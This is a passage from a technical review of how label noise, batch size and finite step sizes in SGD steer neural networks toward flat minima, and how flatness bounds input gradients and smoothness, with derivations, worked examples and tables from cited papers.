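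When a two-layer network is trained on the whole dataset at each step, and a small share of the labels flips at random at every step, the training loss never gets small. The test error, however, is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which is tiny when the input dimension $d$ is much larger than $n^2$. The flips keep the memorised part of the weights bounded while the signal part continues to grow. The proof tracks these two parts instead of the Hessian, so it gives evidence that fresh label noise can suppress memorisation without having to show that the solution is flat.

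Huang and colleagues also compare label flipping with label smoothing, which replaces each label with a fixed mixture of the classes. They warn that training can differ even though the two methods give the same loss on average, because only flipping is random. According to the drift argument, the difference is substantial, because smoothed labels produce no jitter once the network fits them.

### Other optimisers and uneven noise

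The result about the Hessian trace is specific to SGD. Many networks are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step length separately for each weight. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that under label noise Adam instead lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In the toy model this sum is $|a| + |b|$, which leads to the same point, $a = b = 1$. In the sparse regression model it is proportional to a weighted sum of $\sqrt{\beta_j}$, which favours sparsity more strongly than the sum of $\beta_j$ does.

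The result also depends on adding equally strong, independent noise to every output. *Learning the identity* (2026) tests unequal noise in two-layer linear networks that learn to copy a two-dimensional input. One output gets label noise of variance $s$ and the other gets $2 - s$. As $s$ falls, SGD shrinks the first layer and expands the second in one direction, with singular values (the factors by which a layer stretches its input) near $s^{1/4}$ and $s^{-1/4}$. For $s = 10^{-4}$, these are 0.1 and 10. The network still computes the same function, but its Hessian trace is about 25 times that of the balanced solution, so here fresh label noise favours a sharp minimum over a flat one. At $s = 0$, SGD has no finite solution to settle on because the second layer would have to grow without bound.

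## Theory: how batch size limits the minima SGD can settle in

Batch noise disappears once a network fits every training label, so unlike fresh label noise, it can't keep moving SGD along the surface of minima. Batch size can still influence where SGD ends up, because it affects the route to a minimum and because SGD can't stay at some minima when batches are small. Three theories try to describe these effects. One models SGD as a random diffusion, another is about whether small deviations from a minimum grow, and a third is about how steps of finite length differ from a smooth descent. Their predictions differ when the learning rate and batch size rise together, which is how people usually train with large batches.

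### SGD as a diffusion process

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, compare SGD to a particle that slides downhill while random kicks knock it about. If a batch is large enough, its gradient is roughly normally distributed around the full gradient, with covariance $\Sigma_1/B$. One step of SGD is then the same as one step, of duration $\eta$, in a computer simulation of the equation

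$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,dW$$

where $dW$ stands for the tiny independent kicks of Brownian motion. The learning rate and batch size appear only in the ratio $\eta/B$, which physicists would call a temperature. On its own, $\eta$ affects only how coarsely SGD approximates the continuous process.

Multiplying both $\eta$ and $B$ by ten should therefore change very little. SGD takes a tenth as many steps per epoch (one pass through the training set), each ten times as large, and follows the same kind of path. In a test on CIFAR-10, the image classifier VGG11 had nearly the same learning curve with $\eta = 0.001$ and $B = 128$ as with $\eta = 0.005$ and $B = 640$. Raising $\eta$ only by the square root of the increase in $B$, as others had suggested, gave a worse match.

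To connect the temperature with flatness, Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that SGD has reached a bowl with zero loss at the bottom, and that $\Sigma_1$ equals the Hessian $H$. The weights then jitter with variance $\eta/(2B)$ in every direction, and the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\eta}{4B}\operatorname{tr} H$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, an average loss of 0.05 corresponds to a Hessian trace of 100 when $B = 50$ and 1,000 when $B = 500$. So if two runs end with the same loss, the one with smaller batches should be in a flatter region.

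But the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. With squared loss, each example's gradient is zero at an interpolating minimum, so $\Sigma_1$ is zero there, while $H$ generally is not. The assumption $\Sigma_1 = H$ is more natural for cross-entropy when the network's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the labels.

The formula also doesn't predict which of several minima SGD will settle in. To calculate that, Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that SGD runs for an exponentially long time. The odds between two minima then depend on their widths and on their difference in loss divided by the temperature. A high temperature makes the loss difference matter less, which favours the wider minimum. But if both minima have zero loss, as in networks that interpolate, the temperature has no effect on the odds, and so neither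 does batch size.

The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Runs with a higher $\eta/B$ ended at minima with a lower largest eigenvalue. They also replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained until the networks had memorised them. A higher $\eta/B$ again correlated with a smaller Hessian norm ($-0.58$) and with better accuracy on clean validation images, so the ratio matters even for networks that have fitted fixed label noise. It is less clear whether the ratio is the only factor. In numerical tests, Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found that the Hessian and the gradient covariance have separate influences, and that the simpler relationship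 may hold only in the special case where the two match.

The diffusion equation is accurate only for small learning rates. But if $\eta$ goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the temperature also goes to zero, and SGD becomes noiseless gradient descent. Keeping the temperature up requires a larger learning rate, which makes the equation less accurate. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the approximation break down when they started from $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 50$ and multiplied both by larger and larger factors. The validation curves agreed up to a point and then separated, more strongly when the training set was small. The assumption of normally distributed noise also becomes doubtful when a batch is a large part of the dataset.

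### When small deviations grow

Linear stability analysis treats SGD's steps as discrete. It approximates the loss near an interpolating minimum with a quadratic and determines whether SGD, starting slightly off the minimum, returns or moves away. According to *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry* (2024), the advantage of this method over differential equations is that it remains valid when the steps are large.

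Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ with its minimum at 0, and example $i$ has loss $\frac12 h_i\theta^2$. An SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ on a batch with average curvature $h_{\text{batch}}$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h_{\text{batch}}$. At $\theta = 0$ there is no noise, and SGD stays there. Anywhere else the noise is proportional to the deviation, so even a tiny deviation can grow exponentially. SGD can therefore be unable to settle in a minimum that has no batch noise.

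Write $\bar h$ for the mean of the $h_i$ and $s$ for their standard deviation. If the batch is small compared with the dataset, each step multiplies the average squared deviation by

$$(1-\eta\bar h)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B}$$

and the minimum is stable if this is at most 1. Full-batch gradient descent has only the $(1-\eta\bar h)^2$ part, which gives the familiar limit $\bar h \le 2/\eta$.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, so that this limit is 20, and compare two minima with the same average curvature of 10. Every example has curvature 10 at the even minimum. At the uneven one, a tenth of the examples have curvature 100 and the rest have 0, so $s = 30$. Both minima have the same Hessian, and full-batch descent is stable at both. With $B = 1$, SGD is stable at the even minimum, but at the uneven one the average squared deviation grows ninefold at every step. It stops growing only when $B$ is at least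 9.

The general version comes from Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. For squared loss, each example contributes a matrix $H_i = \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top$, whose average is the Hessian $H$. A minimum is stable if no eigenvalue of the following matrix exceeds 1:

$$(I-\eta H)^2 + \frac{n-B}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,\Sigma_H, \qquad \Sigma_H = \frac1n\sum_i (H_i - H)^2$$

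The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_H$ is called the non-uniformity, and it measures how much the curvature varies between examples. Large batches let SGD settle in minima with higher non-uniformity, but the limit on sharpness is $2/\eta$ at every batch size.

The 2020 survey *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* describes a case where SGD started at a minimum found by full-batch descent and left it because it was unstable for SGD. In a VGG-type network on Fashion-MNIST, the measured non-uniformity stayed within the theory's upper limit and was quite close to it.

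The condition of Wu and colleagues is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Mulayoff and Michaeli found the exact threshold in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) and proved that a smaller batch can only lower it. They also showed that SGD has the same threshold as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability roughly $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. With $B = 32$, about 3% of the steps would use a single example. They concluded that even moderate batches give a threshold close to that of full-batch descent.

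The analysis so far concerns the average squared deviation, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, and suppose nine examples in ten have curvature 5 and the rest have 40. A step usually halves the deviation but occasionally triples it and flips its sign. The average square grows by 12.5% per step, yet in a typical run the deviation shrinks by about 40% per step. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) makes the same distinction near the full-batch limit, where batch noise moves the mean-square threshold below $2/\eta$ and the threshold for typical runs above it by about the same amount. SGD therefore does not always leave a minimum that violates the mean-square condition.

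### A bound on the weight gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, extend the analysis from squares to higher powers. They call a minimum stable to order $k$ if the average of the $k$-fold product of the deviation with itself stays bounded under the linearised dynamics. Write $g_{ij}$ for the derivative of the network's output on example $i$ with respect to weight $j$. For squared loss and an interpolating minimum, stability to order $k$ implies, for every weight $j$,

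$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_{ij}^{2k} \le \frac{2^k B^{k-1}}{\eta^k}$$

The cases $k=1$ and $k=2$ are easy to derive in the one-weight model, where $h_i = g_i^2$. For $k=1$, only the average deviation matters. It follows full-batch descent because batch noise averages to zero, so $\bar h$ can be at most $2/\eta$. For $k=2$, the stability condition above rearranges to $\bar h^2 + s^2/B \le 2\bar h/\eta$. The left side is at least $(\bar h^2 + s^2)/B$, which is the mean of $g_i^4$ divided by $B$. The right side is at most $4/\eta^2$ by the $k=1$ bound, so the mean of $g_i^4$ is at most $4B/\eta^2$.

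The bound for $k = 1$ does not contain $B$, so within this theorem batch size acts only through the higher moments. Taking the $2k$-th root turns each bound into a limit on the typical size of a gradient entry, with larger $k$ giving more weight to the steepest examples. For $\eta = 0.1$:

| Order $k$ | Limit at $B = 20$ | Limit at $B = 2{,}000$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 3.2 |
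| 4 | 13.8 | 77.3 | 5.6 |
| $k \to \infty$ | 20 | 200 | 10 |

A hundredfold increase in batch size thus loosens the limit by a factor of 3.2 for $k = 2$, and by at most 10 for any $k$. The change mainly affects the few examples with very large gradients, because a large batch averages each of them with many others, whereas in a small batch one of them can move the weights a long way.

These conditions are necessary but can be loose. The uneven minimum from the earlier example has a mean $g^4$ of 1,000, and the limit is $400B$, so the $k = 2$ bound excludes it only for batches of one or two. But SGD is unstable there in mean square for any batch smaller than nine.

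These bounds are even looser in large networks, because each applies to a single weight and bounding the whole gradient requires summing over all the weights. For $k = 1$, the sum limits the Hessian trace to $2/\eta$ times the number of weights. With squared loss and one output, $H$ has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the full-batch limit on each eigenvalue keeps the trace below $2n/\eta$. This second bound is tighter when the network has more weights than there are training examples.

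*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) gives a much better bound, showing that for SGD, stability limits the trace itself to $2/\eta$, regardless of the number of weights or examples. For full-batch descent, the same limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue. Full-batch descent is SGD with $B = n$, so the limit on the trace must weaken somewhere as the batch grows. The absence of $B$ from the $k = 1$ bound is therefore specific to Ma and Ying's theorem and does not show that batch size has no effect on the trace.

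Ma and Ying also use their bounds to derive limits on the input gradient, which the next section covers. They note that stability theory fits the fast escapes seen in experiments better than diffusion theory does. In diffusion theory, the time SGD needs to leave a sharp minimum grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, while in stability theory it grows only with the logarithm of that height.

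Stability determines which minima SGD can stay at, but not which one it reaches. If minima with traces of 15 and 2 are both stable, nothing in the theory favours the flatter one or pushes SGD away from the sharper one. Fresh label noise would push SGD towards the flatter one, through a regulariser of strength $\lambda = \eta\sigma^2/B$.

### The penalty from finite steps

Each step of gradient descent follows a straight line, even though the gradient changes along the way. Gradient flow, the limit as the step size goes to zero, follows the gradient as it changes. For the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$, one step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, while gradient flow for time $\eta$ multiplies it by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.9048$.

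Barrett and Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) that gradient descent stays closer to the gradient flow of a slightly different loss:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$$

In the example, the modified loss has curvature 1.05 instead of 1, and its flow multiplies $\theta$ by $e^{-0.105} \approx 0.9003$, which reduces the error from about 0.005 to 0.0003. In general, the error of one step is of order $\eta^3$ rather than $\eta^2$. Gradient descent therefore behaves as though the loss included a penalty on steep regions.

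*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out that the same argument applies to a single step of SGD on the loss of the current batch, so the penalty is $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L_{\text{batch}}\|^2$. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a whole epoch in which SGD uses each example once. Each batch gradient depends on the earlier steps. Averaged over all orders of the batches, these dependencies match gradient flow on $L$, except that no batch gradient reflects the change made by its own step. This difference has the same effect as adding the average of the single-batch penalties to $L$.

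Averaging over the random composition of the batches as well gives

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{n-B}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the full gradient. Batch size enters through the $\Gamma$ penalty, which is proportional to $\eta/B$ when the dataset is large. This penalty dominates when batches are small and gradients differ widely between examples.

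To test whether the penalty matters in practice, Smith and colleagues added it explicitly to the loss. They trained a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/512, which is too small to produce much of a penalty on its own. Adding the penalty raised test accuracy substantially, and its best coefficient, 1/64, equaled the best learning rate for training without the added penalty.

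They also ran an experiment in which diffusion theory and finite-step theory make different predictions. They replaced each SGD step with $n_s$ shorter steps on the same batch, with the same total length. This changes nothing to first order in the learning rate, so the temperature is the same, but the finite-step penalty is $n_s$ times weaker. If temperature determined test accuracy, accuracy should not depend on $n_s$. With the learning rate tuned for each version, accuracy was 93.5% for ordinary SGD and 88.8% for 16 short steps. This is strong evidence that temperature is not the full explanation, at least for this network and dataset, though accuracy on clean images is only indirectly related to smoothness.

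The derivation of the penalty requires the total length of the steps in an epoch, $\eta n/B$, to be small, but it is about 24 for 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and rely on their experiments to show that it is still useful. The theory also fails near instability. At curvature 19 and $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.9$, so it jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. A gradient flow in one dimension never crosses the minimum, so no modified loss can reproduce this.

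For a network that interpolates, the penalty has another limitation. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, write it for single-example batches as

$$\frac{\eta}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on example $i$. The penalty favours small weight gradients while the residuals are large, mostly early in training. As the network fits the labels it fades to zero, at sharp and flat minima alike. So the penalty can affect which minimum SGD approaches but cannot move SGD afterwards.

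Fresh label noise would keep the residuals at a typical size of $\sigma$. Putting this into the $\Gamma$ penalty gives $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\operatorname{tr} H$, the leading term of the regulariser that Damian and colleagues derived by a different method. This match suggests that batch noise early in training and fresh label noise late in training penalise much the same quantity, though it isn't a second proof because the assumptions differ.

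### Raising the learning rate and batch size together

Many practitioners follow the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. In diffusion theory, this changes only the accuracy of the approximation. In finite-step theory, it preserves the $\Gamma$ penalty, but the penalty on the full gradient keeps growing because it is proportional to $\eta$ alone. The rule fails once batches are large enough for this penalty to dominate. Smith and colleagues found similar test accuracies at equal $\eta/B$ as long as the batch was not too large.

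Linear stability gives a similar picture. Dividing the one-weight condition by $\eta$ leaves

$$\eta\,\bar h^2 + \frac{\eta}{B}\,s^2 \le 2\bar h$$

so there is again one term in $\eta$ and another in $\eta/B$. For the uneven minimum, with $\bar h = 10$ and $s = 30$, the largest stable learning rates are:

| Batch size $B$ | Largest stable $\eta$ | $\eta/B$ at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
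| 4 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
| Full batch | 0.200 | close to 0 |

At first the limit on $\eta$ rises almost in proportion to the batch size, consistent with the scaling rule, and then it levels off. Starting at the limit for $B = 1$ and quadrupling both $\eta$ and $B$ gives $\eta = 0.08$ and $B = 4$, where this minimum is no longer stable. Multiplying $\eta$ and $B$ by $c$ also divides Ma and Ying's bound on every moment by $c$, so the limits are stricter for a large batch with a scaled-up learning rate than for a small batch with a small one.

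This makes experiments on batch size hard to interpret. Raising $B$ at a fixed learning rate lowers the temperature and the $\Gamma$ penalty, so theory predicts that large batches give sharper minima. Raising both in proportion keeps $\eta/B$ constant but lowers the curvature limit $2/\eta$, so theory could predict no difference or even flatter minima.

### The edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent usually comes close to the limit $2/\eta$ in practice, as Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). The largest Hessian eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. With small batches, they saw lower curvature but no fixed level, and they found no evidence that SGD trains right at the limit set by Wu and colleagues' condition.

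Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identify a different quantity that does settle at $2/\eta$ under SGD. They call it batch sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L_{\text{batch}}^\top\, H_{\text{batch}}\, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla L_{\text{batch}}\|^2\right]}$$

Batch sharpness is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, which is roughly the curvature along SGD's next step. In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, batch sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ for every batch size and stayed there. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian levelled off below that, at lower values for smaller batches.

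They also changed the settings mid-training. Cutting the batch size or raising the learning rate made the loss spike and pushed the largest eigenvalue down, even though that eigenvalue was below $2/\eta$ both before and after the change. Increasing the batch size let the curvature rise again. These interventions are better evidence for a causal effect than a comparison of finished networks. The final curvature also depended on the history of the run, so a network that switches to a new learning rate halfway may not end with the same curvature as one trained at that rate from the start.

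Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, give figures for the size of the effect. They trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta = 0.01$, so that $2/\eta = 200$, and measured the largest eigenvalue once it had levelled off:

| Network | $B = 50$ | $B = 1{,}000$ | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh activation | 190.8 | 207.4 | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 131 | – | 202 |

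The difference is 8% in the fully connected network and 35% in the convolutional one. The 35% difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderate batches behave almost like full-batch descent. However, that idea comes from a result about stability at an interpolating minimum, and these networks may not have reached one.

Their explanation starts from the full-batch case. When the curvature passes $2/\eta$, the weights begin to swing back and forth across the valley in the steepest direction. The swings lower the curvature through the third derivative of the loss, just as jitter does under label noise. The curvature levels off when this effect cancels the tendency of training to raise it. With small batches, gradient noise supplies part of the swinging, so the balance occurs at a lower curvature. The predicted gap is

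$$\frac{\eta\, q\,\sigma_u^2}{4p}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the batch gradient in the steepest direction, $p$ is how strongly training raises the curvature, and $q$ is how strongly the swings lower it. Since $\sigma_u^2$ is proportional to $1/B$, the gap should be too. Across five batch sizes from 50 to 1,000 it fell somewhat faster, as $B^{-1.27}$.

Andreyev and Beneventano report that no power law fits their measurements. The disagreement may come partly from how the gap is defined, since they measure it from $2/\eta$ and Liao and colleagues measure it from the full-batch plateau. In the fully connected network, the plateau at $B = 1{,}000$ is above 200, so its gap from $2/\eta$ would be negative and no power law could fit.

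The two papers also differ on what kind of noise keeps the curvature below $2/\eta$. In Liao and colleagues' formula, gradient noise is enough. Andreyev and Beneventano added normally distributed noise to full-batch descent, with variance either equal for all weights or matched to SGD's for each weight, and the curvature still went to $2/\eta$. It levelled off lower only when they produced the noise by randomly reweighting the training examples, which makes both the gradient and the curvature vary from step to step. This result is hard for diffusion theory to explain, because in that theory the batches affect only the gradient.

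*Stochastic learning flow* derives a threshold that combines variation in curvature between batches, which linear stability analysis also includes, with gradient noise acting through the third derivative. The gradient-noise part vanishes at an interpolating minimum, leaving only the variation in curvature. The linear analysis therefore probably captures the effect that remains once a network fits all its labels.

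These measurements come from image classifiers trained mostly with squared loss, a constant learning rate and no momentum. Momentum seems to make batch size matter more. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), the limit on curvature with momentum $\beta$ is about $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones. At $\eta = 0.01$ and the usual $\beta = 0.9$, the limits are about 20 and 380, compared with 200 for both without momentum.

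## Theory: when a flat minimum is a smooth function

Fresh label noise and small batches both favour flat minima, but flatness describes how the loss changes with the weights, while smoothness describes how the function changes with the input. The two-weight network $abx$ computes the same function at a flat minimum and at a sharp one, so flatness alone cannot make the function smoother. In most networks, the first layer links the two because it multiplies the input by a matrix of weights. Ma and Ying used this multiplication to derive a bound on the input gradient from a bound on curvature.

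### From weight gradients to input gradients

Write $W_1$ for the first layer's weight matrix and $z = W_1x$ for its product with the input. For a network with a single output $f$, let $\delta = \partial f/\partial z$ be the derivative of everything after that product. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = \delta\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top \delta$$

Both gradients contain $\delta$. The weight gradient has norm exactly $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and the input gradient has norm at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. Therefore

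$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

The same result follows from comparing a small change in the input with a small change in the weights. Changing the input by $\Delta x$ changes $z$ by $W_1\Delta x$. Adding the matrix $W_1\Delta x\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W_1$ instead changes $z$ by the same amount, and this matrix has norm at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\Delta x\|/\|x\|$. A network whose output barely responds to small weight changes therefore also barely responds to small input changes, unless $\|W_1\|$ is large or $\|x\|$ is small.

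At an interpolating minimum under squared loss, the Hessian trace equals the mean squared weight gradient. The first layer contributes only part of that, so averaging the squared inequality over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{tr}H$$

The left-hand side is the geometric complexity. If $\|W_1\| = 2$, every input has norm at least 10, and the trace is 100, then the root mean square input gradient is at most 2. Lowering the trace to 25 lowers this limit to 1. Wu and Su's stability result limits the trace to $2/\eta$ for SGD, so the gradient limit can be computed without measuring curvature. With $\eta = 0.1$, the trace is at most 20, and the gradient limit in this example is about 0.9.

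Ma and Ying also measured both gradients in trained networks. They used a fully connected network on five classes of Fashion-MNIST, a small VGG-type network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and a residual network on ten classes of CIFAR-100, with five runs for each combination of learning rate and batch size. Networks with small weight gradients strongly tended to have small input gradients. This is useful extra evidence, because the inequality only sets an upper bound and doesn't require a correlation. But the correlation could also arise because the learning rate or batch size changed each gradient separately.

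### Why the loss function matters

The step from weight gradients to the trace fails for cross-entropy. For example, suppose a linear classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with the logistic loss has one training example and gives it a score of 5 for the correct class. The Hessian trace is $s(1-s)\|x\|^2$, where $s \approx 0.993$ is the predicted probability of that class. Doubling $w$ raises the score to 10 and doubles the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input, but the trace falls by a factor of about 146 and the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

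In a network trained with cross-entropy to nearly zero loss, a low trace may therefore reflect little more than large scores. Fresh label flips fix this because, with 10% flips, the average loss is lowest at a score of $\log 9$, where $s = 0.9$. If the network reaches that score on every example, the trace is 0.09 times the mean squared weight gradient, and the argument holds again with a different constant.

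### Rescaling the layers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation of generalization. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive factor $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. But this rescaling divides the first layer's part of the Hessian trace by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's part by $\alpha^2$. If both parts are 50, choosing $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the trace from 100 to 5,000.5.

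Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. The proof was meant to challenge the claim that flat minima give better accuracy on new data, but it applies equally to the claim that they give smoother functions, because the rescaled network has the same input gradient everywhere as the original.

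The rescaling objection weakens flatness alone as a measure of smoothness more than it weakens the inequality. Shrinking the first layer by a factor of ten divides $\|W_1\|^2$ by 100 and multiplies the first layer's part of the trace by 100, so their product stays the same. Rescaling therefore doesn't change a bound that uses only this part of the trace. It also can't make the full trace arbitrarily small. If the two parts are $T_1$ and $T_2$, no choice of $\alpha$ brings their sum below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. A smooth function can thus have an extremely sharp minimum, but rescaling can't make every function look flat.

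Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes each weight vector as a length times a direction $v/\|v\|$, so multiplying $v$ by any positive number leaves the function unchanged. According to Dinh and colleagues, this rescaling can make any minimum arbitrarily sharp or arbitrarily flat, as measured by the nonzero curvatures with respect to $v$.

Ma and Ying reply that SGD does not find badly unbalanced networks in practice. In the limit of small steps, the squared norm of each ReLU unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant during training, so one layer cannot grow alone. Larger steps change this difference slightly, and in the $abx$ network fresh label noise evens out the weights. There is also some evidence that SGD may leave a network that rescaling has made artificially sharp. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports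 that the large gradients after a rescaling can move SGD to weights that compute a different function.

Balance still lets all the layers grow together, so $\|W_1\|$ has to be measured. Ma and Ying did this for the fully connected network, which has three hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, and averaged the results:

| Training steps | $\lVert W_1\rVert$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.032 |
| 100 | 1.034 |
| 1,000 | 1.218 |
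| 10,000 | 2.011 |
| 20,000 | 2.257 |
| 50,000 | 2.270 |

The squared norm grew by a factor of 4.8, which at a constant trace loosens the limit on the mean squared input gradient by the same factor. Nearly all of the growth came in the first 20,000 steps, which is reasonable evidence against $\|W_1\|$ growing indefinitely. It does not show whether small and large batches end with different values of $\|W_1\|$, which would change the limit even if the traces were equal.

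Dinh and colleagues made the related point that input gradients depend on how the input is represented. Dividing pixel values by 255 makes every input gradient 255 times larger, but it also makes every perturbation 255 times smaller, so it doesn't affect robustness. If preprocessing rescales each pixel differently, no single factor can correct for it. Input gradients are therefore comparable only between networks whose inputs are preprocessed the same way.

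### Using every layer

The first layer isn't special. Layer $i$ multiplies its own input, $h_{i-1}(x)$, by its own matrix $W_i$, so a change to $W_i$ can also reproduce the effect of a small change to $x$. The transfer theorem of Dherin and colleagues combines all the layers. For a single output and fully connected layers,

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \le \frac{\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2}{T_1^2 + \dots + T_l^2}, \qquad T_i^2 = \frac{1 + q_i^2}{(s_i\,\|W_i\|)^2}$$

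Here $q_i$ is the norm of $h_{i-1}(x)$, and $s_i$ is the largest factor by which the layers before layer $i$ stretch a small change to $x$. For the first layer, $q_1 = \|x\|$ and $s_1 = 1$. The 1 in the numerator comes from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. For a ten-class image classifier, the right-hand side is 10 times larger. Keeping only $T_1$ gives Ma and Ying's inequality, slightly improved by the bias term, and adding the term for each further layer tightens it.

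In the $abx$ network, including the extra layers tightens the limit on the squared input gradient. The network has no biases, so the 1 drops out of the denominator, leaving $1/a^2 + 1/b^2$ at $x = 1$. The squared weight gradient and the denominator are both 2 at $a = b = 1$, and both 100.01 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. The limit is therefore 1 in both cases, which is the exact value of the squared input gradient. The first-layer version gives 2 for the balanced weights and about 10,000 for the unbalanced ones.

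More generally, in a network without biases, the theorem's limit is a weighted average of the limits that the layers give separately. Rescaling changes how much each layer counts in the average but does not change the separate limits.

However, the $T_i$ can change during training. Dherin and colleagues expect that reducing the weight gradients will also reduce geometric complexity only if the sum of the $T_i^2$ shrinks more slowly than the squared weight gradient. If a smaller batch halves both, the theorem gives no reason to expect a smoother network.

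Gamba and colleagues prove the first-layer inequality for networks with several outputs and extend it to the input gradient of the loss. Near a minimum under squared loss, to leading order,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|^2 \lesssim \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\; 2\,\ell_{\max}\operatorname{tr}H$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any training example. The factor $\ell_{\max}$ makes this limit less reassuring than it looks. The input gradient of the squared loss is the residual times the input gradient of the network. With a residual of 0.001 and a network gradient of 10, the loss gradient is only 0.01, and it vanishes at exact interpolation however steep the network is. An attack such as FGSM follows the loss gradient, so a tiny value may indicate gradient masking instead of robustness.

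Their experiments give better support for the link. They trained convolutional and residual networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. The Hessian trace and the empirical Lipschitz constant both rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training set, then fell. The measured trace therefore reproduces the fall in the Lipschitz constant, which a limit that grows with the number of weights, like the one Ma and Ying derive from stability, cannot do. It does so even though these networks used cross-entropy, for which the derivation doesn't strictly hold.

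### From training points to their surroundings

Adversarial robustness depends on the worst nearby input, which these averages can miss. Ma and Ying approach the worst case in two steps, starting with higher moments. If a minimum is stable to order $k$ and the network has $N$ weights, then

$$\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_{2k}^{2k}\right)^{\frac{1}{2k}} \le \frac{\|W_1^\top\|_{2k}}{\min_i\|x_i\|_{2k}}\left(\frac NB\right)^{\frac{1}{2k}}\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\eta}}$$

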